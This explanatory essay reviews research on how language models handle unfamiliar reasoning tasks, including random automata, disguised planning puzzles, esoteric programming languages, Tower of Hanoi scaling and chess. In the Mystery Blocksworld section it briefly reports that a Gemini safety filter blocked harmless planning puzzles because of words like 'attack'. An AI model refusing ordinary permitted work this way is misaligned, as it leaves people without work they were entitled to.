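Puzzles that reorder the alphabet are still a well-known kind of puzzle, based on a familiar original. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) used small artificial languages with no familiar original, chosen at random by a computer, and tested whether models could learn the rules from examples in the prompt.

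A language here is a set of strings, and a deterministic finite automaton is a simple machine that decides which strings belong to it. The machine reads a string one letter at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next letter determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and a string belongs to the language if the machine ends in one of them.

One of the automata in the study adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 3. The letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the three states are the possible remainders. Suppose the automaton accepts a string when the final remainder is 0. On the string c b b c, the running remainders are 2, 0, 1 and 0, so it accepts. Without the last letter, it stops at 1 and rejects.

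Gupta and colleagues made two tasks out of each automaton:

- In the recognition task, the prompt shows a string of 30 letters, each followed by a 1 if the machine would accept the string up to that point and a 0 if it wouldn't. The last digit is missing, and the model must supply it. For the short string above, the prompt would read c0b1b0c and the answer would be 1.
- In the generation task, the prompt lists 30 strings of ten letters that the machine accepts, followed by five letters that begin none of them. The model must add one to five letters so that the machine accepts the result.

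Generation is harder to do by reasoning because the examples show only where the machine ended up, not the states it passed through.

Random sampling guards against memorised answers. The exact prompts are almost certainly new, since three letters can form about 206 trillion strings of length 30. Choosing the rules at random also avoids favouring textbook examples such as "an even number of a's", which people tend to pick when they invent a test.

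The rules may not be new, however. An automaton with three states and three letters has nine transitions, each leading to one of three states, and each state either accepts or doesn't. That makes 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464 machines, or only 78,786 if we ignore the names of the two states other than the starting one. Many of these describe the same language, and some describe very simple ones, such as all strings that end in a. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the training data could contain every machine in a set this small, and that only larger automata would rule this out. Their test is therefore better evidence about learning an unlabelled rule from examples than about learning a rule nobody has written down.

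#### Counting short sequences

The models were compared mainly with n-gram programs, which only look for repeats of short sequences. For the recognition task, a 5-gram program takes the last four symbols of the prompt, finds where they occurred before, and predicts whatever came next. If it finds no match, it tries the last three symbols, and so on.

In one example, the rule is "accept if the number of a's is even" and the prompt is a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a, which ends in 1a0a. The same four symbols occur earlier, followed by a 1, so the program correctly predicts 1 without checking whether the number of a's is even. Such a program can't solve every case, because it doesn't track the machine's state. In the remainder machine, for example, a 0 can mean a remainder of 1 or 2.

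The table shows each model's percentage accuracy with the better of two prompts, one that asked for an immediate answer and one that asked for reasoning first. Neither prompt mentioned automata.

| Method or model | Recognition | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Try every three-state automaton | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| 2-gram | 74.5 | 83.3 |
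| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.2 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Always the same digit, or random letters | 68.9 | 53.3 |

No model matched the 4-gram program on either task. Size made little difference to recognition. Llama 3 scored 87.7% with 70 billion parameters and almost the same with 8 billion. Asking the ordinary models to reason made them worse at recognition. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 83.7% to 67.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.9% to 74.2%. They seem to have picked up some of the pattern when simply continuing the text but lost it when trying to describe it.

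Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages and have no general theory of language to apply to new ones. The results in their table fit this conclusion, but the results from prompts that described the structure of the task are hard to reconcile with it. In one such prompt, each state became a room with red or green walls and three portals to other rooms. GPT-5's recognition score rose to 96.6% with this prompt, level with the program that tries every automaton, and the smaller o3-mini reached 92.4%. GPT-5 scored 96.7% with another prompt, which described the rule as a three-state automaton. Neither prompt included the transitions, so GPT-5 must have worked them out from the 29 digits it could see.

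GPT-5 therefore lacked the right kind of hypothesis, but could find the particular rule once it had one. The n-gram programs didn't have to come up with a hypothesis, because a programmer had already decided that they should look for short repeats, so the comparison is a little unfair to the language models. Still, a good reasoner might be expected to try something as simple as looking for repeats in an unexplained string of letters and digits, and GPT-5 apparently didn't do so reliably.

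On the generation task, GPT-5 scored 87.5% with the rooms, about level with the 3-gram and 4-gram programs. With the technical description it scored 66.0%, worse than with no explanation at all. The two prompts describe the same structure, so the gap of more than 20 points suggests that wording still mattered a great deal. The GPT-5 test used only 30 automata because of the cost, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% intervals do not overlap (83.1% to 91.5% with the rooms and 58.9% to 72.8% with the technical description).

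The study compares models only with programs, so we can't tell whether an unprepared person would also fail to beat the 4-gram program. The difficulty isn't built into the transformer, the type of network that language models use. In earlier work that Gupta and colleagues cite, transformers trained on automata with four to twelve states inferred new automata from examples better than n-gram programs did.

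### A test based on compression

Some researchers would measure novelty mathematically instead of inventing a new puzzle. The algorithmic complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a typical run of coin tosses can't be produced by a program much shorter than the run itself. On this view, a solver has understood a sequence if it finds a short program that generates it.

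Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, a paper from Hector Zenil's group that *Nature Communications* published in June 2026, built a test on this idea. They gave models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. A model may simply print the sequence, or it may list the positions of the 1s (for 0100101, these are 2, 5 and 7). The researchers regard both as copying. The score is

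φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences with a correct formula of a better kind, ρ₂ the share with correct lists of positions, and ρ₃ the share printed correctly. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and rewards compression. GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model, 0.042, and it got there by listing positions for every sequence (0.419 × 1.000/10). Several newer models scored zero, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5.

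It is much more likely that the newer models that scored zero tried to find a formula and got it wrong, or that the scoring didn't recognise their answers, than that they had lost the ability to copy a short row of digits. Copying the sequence would have counted as correct, and several older models did that for all 100. The researchers read these results as a decline in basic reasoning from one generation to the next, which is hard to believe.

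Printing the string may also sometimes be the best answer. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed by that much. For a short string without a strong pattern, any formula is likely to be longer than the string itself.

The paper contrasts the models with the group's own method, which runs a huge number of small programs in advance and records what they produce. This method scores a perfect 1.000 by design. The researchers also use it to calculate the δ terms, so it is not much of a benchmark for the models.

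Models did better on sequences of whole numbers, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to memorisation. That may be part of the reason, since famous number sequences are all over the web. But a few terms of 1, 4, 9, 16 also narrow down the possible rules far more than a few binary digits do, so models would probably have scored higher even without memorisation. The test adds little to the evidence from the random automata.

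### Linguistics puzzles in disguise

Linguistics olympiads set puzzles in which a contestant gets a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the grammar, and translates new sentences. As with the random automata, the solver must infer rules from examples. But these rules come from real languages, which is a problem when testing a model because it may already know the language.

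LingOly-TOO deals with this by disguising the spelling. In Swahili, *ninasoma* means "I am reading", *anasoma* "she is reading" and *ninapika* "I am cooking". If we consistently replace some consonants, these might become *didavoga*, *adavoga* and *didatiba*. A solver can still see that *dida-* goes with "I" and *ada-* with "she", and infer that "she is cooking" is *adatiba*, but having read a lot of Swahili no longer gives the answer directly.

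*Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a task current models can manage without a chain of thought, and its tests include these puzzles. Four medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad estimated that the problem sheets take people from 8 minutes at the easiest level to 75 minutes at the hardest, so each sheet is a far more substantial task than a single letter-string analogy.

The disguise prevents a model from using stored translations but not general knowledge about languages, so *Think Fast* goes slightly too far in describing it as removing any benefit from memorisation. A model trained on grammars of hundreds of languages can use the fact that verbs often mark their subject with a prefix to guess where to look. Contestants use the same kind of knowledge, and few people would call that reciting, so a test of generalisation should probably allow it.

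### Obscure programming languages

Programmers have invented languages that nobody would use for real work. Brainfuck, one of the best known, has eight commands, each a single character. They move a pointer along a row of cells, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat a section of code. To add the number in one cell to the next cell, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which subtracts 1 from the first cell, adds 1 to the second, and repeats until the first cell reaches 0. In principle Brainfuck can compute anything that Python can, but even simple programs are tedious to write.

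*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in Brainfuck and four other programming languages: Befunge-98, which lays out code on a grid; Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play; and Unlambda, which builds everything from a few basic functions. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. A solution counts only if it passes all six test cases.

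The five models included GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best of them solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model scored above 6.2% with full documentation in the prompt, and three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The highest score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% on Befunge-98, achieved when it could see the results of its program and try again up to five times. It solved nine problems, all from the easiest of four levels. No model solved a harder problem in any of the five obscure languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

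Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to lack of training data. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. One objection is that these languages are hard for everyone. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and even some open mathematical problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain single-digit scores. But those successes came in notations that suit the task, so they don't show how well a model should write Brainfuck, which most professional programmers would also find hard. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper test would need to vary the amount of training on an invented language of matched difficulty.

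The paper's counts of GitHub projects also fit the explanation poorly. Befunge-98 has 86 and Whitespace has 125, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and scored zero in Whitespace.

#### What changed when models could use tools

The project's website, *EsoLang-Bench*, reported in March 2026 that coding agents did only somewhat better. These agents are models set up to write files, run programs and revise their work over many steps. They had interpreters for the languages, and the highest score was 13.8%, on Brainfuck.

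By June, some agents could solve most of the problems. The same lab's follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), tested six agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda. According to its results page, GPT-5.4 at the highest setting solved 99.7% of the problems on average, including every one in Whitespace. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, and the open model Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

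The strongest agents mostly avoided writing the obscure languages by hand. Instead, they wrote programs in a familiar language that generated the code, a technique called metaprogramming. For example, a Brainfuck program can print the letter A by using 65 plus signs to raise an empty cell to 65, the code for A, and then printing the cell. A short line of Python can generate exactly 65 plus signs. The agents built reusable pieces of this kind and tested the output as they went. When the researchers banned the method, the agents did worse on Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

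These results greatly weaken the case that GPT-5.4 fails for lack of training data. Whitespace was as rare in the training data for the agent as for the prompted model, yet GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the problems when prompted to solving all of them as an agent. Whitespace was the easiest of the four languages, or tied for the easiest, for all six agents. A script can print the right invisible characters every time, which suggests that the earlier scores of zero came largely from the difficulty of writing them directly. The original test also capped each response at 32,000 tokens, which may have cut some attempts short if the cap included the model's reasoning.

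The agents may have turned part of an unfamiliar task back into a familiar one. The 80 problems are standard exercises, so a model may well remember how to solve them in Python, and people have published programs that generate Brainfuck. But the agents still had to learn how each language behaves from documentation and experiments, and then build a correct translation into it, as human programmers do when they write a compiler. GPT-4 had done something similar on a small scale when it used code to count through a shuffled alphabet.

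Written advice on the successful strategy barely helped the other agents. Working helper code raised the scores of mid-scoring agents, but the weakest still failed. Sonnet 4.6 solved every Whitespace problem but only 15% of the Brainfuck problems.

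## Planning puzzles that are renamed or made longer

The obscure programming languages were both unfamiliar and laborious, so it was hard to tell which made the models fail. Planning puzzles let researchers vary the two separately. They can rename everything in a puzzle, which makes the text unfamiliar but leaves the solution the same, or they can keep the familiar text and make the solution longer.

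### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is an old test problem for planning software. A few blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange them. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, and stack it on another block. It can only take a block with nothing on top of it. If block b is on block c and the goal is to have c on b, the plan is to unstack b from c, put b down, pick c up and stack c on b.

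*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from Arizona State University, also contains a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. In it, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome", while "b is on c" becomes "b craves c". The plan above becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b". A later version replaces all the names with random strings. The table shows how the prompts describe picking up a block.

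| Version | Action | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Pick up a block | The block is clear, it is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand is holding the block |
| Mystery | Attack object | Province object, Planet object, Harmony | Pain object |
| Random | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_0 | tv30k33pzoulq16w object_0, af9tse23ljclsqad object_0, cql4o62p1yeke3ok | a46zhwykn6jvbabk object_0 |

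In every version, the action makes the three facts in the third column false. The prompt states all of this, so a solver can find the plan without knowing what the words stand for.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest solutions take 2 to 16 steps. They also ran Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions). The table gives the percentage solved when the prompt contained no worked example.

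| Model or program | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 1 | – |
| o1-mini | 57 | 19 | – |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 | 37 |
| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A worked example raised GPT-4's score on the Mystery version to 4%, and no ordinary model reached 5%. Earlier models scored zero on the version with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues take these results as a sign that ordinary language models plan by "approximate retrieval", which is how Kambhampati views such models in general.

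To test whether GPT-4 failed only because it couldn't work out what the strange words meant, the researchers added a glossary to the prompt, explaining that "harmony" means an empty hand, "attack" means picking up a block, and so on. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. It therefore couldn't reliably translate the problem, plan in ordinary terms and translate the plan back. But it also failed about two thirds of the plain problems, so it had little planning skill to carry over.

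The new names can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answers on the Mystery version because a safety filter rated the exchange as possibly dangerous. Words like "attack" and "pain" presumably triggered the filter.

o1-preview's results don't fit a simple story about retrieval. A model that only matched familiar phrases should have scored near zero under both disguises, as its predecessors did. It did have to work harder, taking 83 seconds on average for a Mystery problem and 111 for a random one, compared with 40 for a plain one. The random version was meant to rule out contamination, since the Mystery names had been public for two years. But the researchers changed the format of the prompt as well as the names, so the drop from 53% to 37% needn't be due to leaked problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, found a similar gap in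 another planning domain, where o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

### Some disguises are harder than others

The choice of names greatly affects accuracy. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block puzzles under fifteen different sets of names. The model solved 96% of the plain puzzles, but its accuracy on the renamed ones ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names described a different coherent process, such as planting and harvesting or the stages of a legal case, and better when they were unconnected words. Similarly, when Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the symbols of a programming language, GPT-4o-mini made more errors with a plus sign that meant minus than with a letter from an unknown alphabet.

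When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated it back. Its chain of thought ran to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 under the other names. Kharlapenko and colleagues found no sign that the model recognised Blocksworld under the other fourteen sets of names. They infer that some version of the random-string puzzle was in the training data, which would make it more familiar to the model than a version made of English words.

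The researchers also examined how the model represents actions internally as it reasons. At each layer, a model represents a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for each action at regular points in the chain of thought. The lists for the same action under different names became more alike as the reasoning went on. Their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans.

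To test whether this growing similarity helps the model solve the puzzle or is only a by-product of solving it, the researchers inserted lists from late in successful attempts early in new ones. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The gain is modest, but it is good evidence that the model gives "attack" a working meaning based on the rules in the prompt, and that this meaning helps it plan. QwQ-32B's base model developed similar lists when it read QwQ-32B's chains of thought, so reasoning training probably taught the model to write enough text to use this ability rather than creating it.

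### Language models against classical planners

Five blocks is a very small planning problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set far larger ones in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since updated their results with models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and a lift delivering passengers to their floors. The models received the rules in the formal language that planning programs use, along with solved examples from two other domains. They had one attempt at each task and no tools. The planning programs used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long, and a program checked every step.

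| System | Solved with usual names (of 360) | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small for a single run. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (39) than with the usual ones (35), which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. The planners were well ahead in some domains. All three solved every lift task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of 45, and LAMA solved 34 planetary rover tasks, compared with 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The planners typically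 need only seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

Renaming still lowered the score of every language model that had solved any tasks, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's drop may have been small because it identified the original puzzles despite the new names, as QwQ-32B had done. Gemini's chains of thought show that it consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Sokoban, floor painting and parcel transport) and never identified the other four.

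When the tasks were disguised, the number the model solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If the model had succeeded mostly by recalling known domains, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The equal drop of seven tasks is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a problem without writing this down.

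### Tower of Hanoi and the collapse in accuracy

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes form a stack on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver first has to move the n − 1 disks above it to the middle peg. After moving the largest disk, the solver has to move those n − 1 disks again to put them on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

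T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1,

which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, but the method stays the same.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple that caused a wide public dispute, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours and have to swap sides. A checker may slide forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
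- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones.
- In Blocks World, the solver has to merge two stacks into one, alternating between them. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

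*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trains small models on the same puzzles. The Apple team instead prompted existing models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and, for some tests, o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

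The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Claude's chains of thought changed in a similar way. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on trying wrong ones. It found the solution late on medium puzzles and never found it on hard ones. The models reasoned more as the puzzles got larger, but began to reason less close to the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see the drop as a basic limit on how far reasoning models can scale up their effort.

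A model that still knew the method but made small random mistakes would show much the same sudden collapse in accuracy as one that had lost the method. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, 18.2% of the time. A solver that gets each move right with probability 0.9933, independently of the others, would do equally well, since 0.9933²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.18. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, the same solver would succeed 81% of the time with five disks and only 3% of the time with nine.

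A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first mistake should then come at about the same point in every large puzzle. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. So the longer puzzle seems to have made Claude more error-prone from early on.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report sharp drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle for a group of models that includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a genuine reasoner would get worse gradually, whereas a pattern matcher would collapse. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. It raises the chance of a correct move to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of disks, so accuracy collapses for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, however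 well it reasons. They also define the threshold of collapse as the point where accuracy falls fastest, but every falling curve has such a point, even a gradual one. The drops may well be real, but they don't show whether the models are reasoning or matching patterns.

### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply to the Apple paper, and Alex Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen blames the models' failures on the length of the answers that the test required. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks take 40,950 tokens, but thirteen take 81,910, which is over the 64,000-token limit for Claude and the DeepSeek models. These models could not have passed with thirteen disks, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves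 out everything above twelve.

The token limit doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy, because a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that accuracy falls well before the limit. (An earlier version of his paper put the limit lower because it assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step.) He argues instead that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain unfinished lists but not illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes after about 40 of the 255 moves.

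His observation is more useful for explaining why the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. He notes that with many disks, the models skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the list of moves. Someone who already knows the method has nothing to work out beforehand, so a short chain of thought doesn't necessarily mean the model gave up. Skipping the steps may still have been a bad choice, since writing out the positions of the disks would have helped avoid mistakes.

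Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers in the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, and mostly made legal moves back and forth without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which gave its models 30,000 tokens, also concludes that token limits were not the main obstacle in this puzzle.

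A shortage of tokens is therefore a poor explanation for the failures at eight disks. Accumulated mistakes could still explain them, because the solver must make 255 correct moves in a row even when it gives the solution in small portions. Splitting the solution may also add difficulty, since the solver has to work out the next move from a half-finished position.

### Faulty puzzles

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the original paper had counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. He adds that the models were given zero even when they recognised that the puzzles were impossible, but he doesn't say how often they did. Earlier evidence suggests it may not have been often. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote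 a full plan for 54.

The revised Apple paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining only vaguely that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. But Shojaee and colleagues are right that their finding doesn't depend on those puzzles, because most of their models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two. That puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and Claude went wrong at about the fourth.

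But not all reasoning models failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the puzzles that used a two-person boat. It also solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That solution takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the solver can repeat this until everyone is over. Every actor travels with the right agent, so no conflict can arise. The model did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences work, so the number of moves was clearly a bad measure of difficulty.

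Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the simulator also accepted longer ones. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less work than devising one.

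This is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model that has learned the algorithm gains little from reading it again. The version in the prompt is also hard to follow by hand because it calls itself repeatedly, so the solver has to keep track of unfinished steps nested as many levels deep as there are disks. An easier rule is to move the smallest disk to the next peg on every other move, always going round in the same direction, and in between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

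To address the point about prior knowledge, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle, and supplying the algorithm again brought no real improvement. But that algorithm tries every legal move in turn and backs up at dead ends, so a model following it would have to write out the entire search. The Tower of Hanoi result is a fair sign that models had trouble executing a known procedure, but the Checker Jumping result adds little evidence of this.

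Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves directly. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000. However, he ran too few trials to give reliable accuracy figures.

The Apple team reply that using a tool doesn't show whether a model can reason on its own, just as a student can't use software to pass an exam on doing integrals by hand. They also note that programs for these puzzles probably exist in the training data. This second point is strong, since the Tower of Hanoi program is among the easiest to recall, but it also weakens their broader claim. A program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks is a fully general solution, so a model that can write it knows more than the moves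 for small towers. In mid-2025, the models couldn't apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake.

### Is a longer puzzle a new one?

A renamed puzzle differs from the training data in its wording. Even if the plan has only four steps, the solver has to work out from the rules in the prompt what an action called "attack" does. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi is much less novel, because the wording and the method are familiar and only the particular list of 1,023 moves may be missing from the training data. A competent solver could produce that list without having seen it. Failure on the renamed puzzle is therefore a reason to doubt that the model had a general method, while failure on the longer one mainly raises doubts about how reliably it can apply the method.

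In some puzzles, added length does more harm because each move also becomes harder to choose. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. It solved 24% of them, compared with 98% of the small ones, and most of its successes took fewer than 28 steps. Occasional slips can't account for this drop, because a solver that succeeds on 98% of eight-step plans would still succeed on about 90% of forty-step plans at the same error rate per step. With more blocks there are more possible moves at each step, and o1-preview also seems to have had a cap on how much it could reason.

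A larger puzzle can require a new idea, as River Crossing does with five pairs and a boat for three. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters here too, because large river puzzles may be rarer on the web. That may partly explain the gap, but the puzzles also differ in how the solver chooses moves. A simple rule determines each move of the tower, whereas every crossing requires the solver to check the boat and both banks for conflicts.

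Later models can write much longer plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the best models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift puzzle. The collapse after about a hundred moves was therefore specific to particular models and puzzles. There is still a limit, since GPT-5 solved only 21 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks with the usual names. It solved 12 with random names, so for that model the unfamiliar wording added to the difficulty of large problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 with the usual names and 31 with random ones.

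## Chess positions that do not arise in play

Renaming a planning puzzle changes its wording, and adding blocks or disks makes the solution longer. In chess, a researcher can leave the rules, the notation and the length of the answer alone and make only the position less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in each of 1,500 positions, divided into three sets of 500:

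- Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The search for them began at the starting position and stopped once it had found 500, so they are all common openings.
- For the intermediate set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. The boards look disorderly, but nearly all the pieces are still on them.
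- For the random set, a program placed the two kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares. It rejected boards that break the rules, such as those where the side that has just moved is in check.

The models' training data are secret, so the database serves as a stand-in. This is reasonable for common openings, which books and websites discuss at length. It is also reasonable for randomly arranged boards, because chess has about 10⁴³ possible positions and a random one with this many pieces is almost certainly new.

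### Measuring a bad move

A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. To measure how bad a move is, the researchers had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate the position before and after it, from the point of view of the player making the move. The centipawn loss is

loss = min(max(0, before − after), 1000).

A loss under 10 means the move is about as good as the engine's choice, and a loss well over 100 means it is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

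Pleiss and colleagues then divide the average loss on unfamiliar positions by the average loss on familiar ones. A ratio of 1 would mean a model plays equally well on both. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the ratio between the random and familiar sets is 298.81 / 11.72, or about 25. With minimal reasoning, it is about 16.

These ratios are less informative than they look because the loss on familiar positions is so small. The models also gave each move in a second notation. When the researchers scored those moves with a shallower engine search, GPT-5's ratio with moderate reasoning became 286.80 / 9.29, or about 31. Most of that change comes from a difference of about two centipawns in the loss on familiar positions.

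A model can also know the rules well and still have a high ratio. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, made no illegal moves in any position, but its average loss ranged from 3.91 on its best set to 53.73 on its worst, a ratio of about 14. Mistakes tend to be smaller in openings. Even a random legal move in the familiar set loses only about one pawn's worth of value on average, while the wrong move on a random board can lose a queen.

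### Illegal moves

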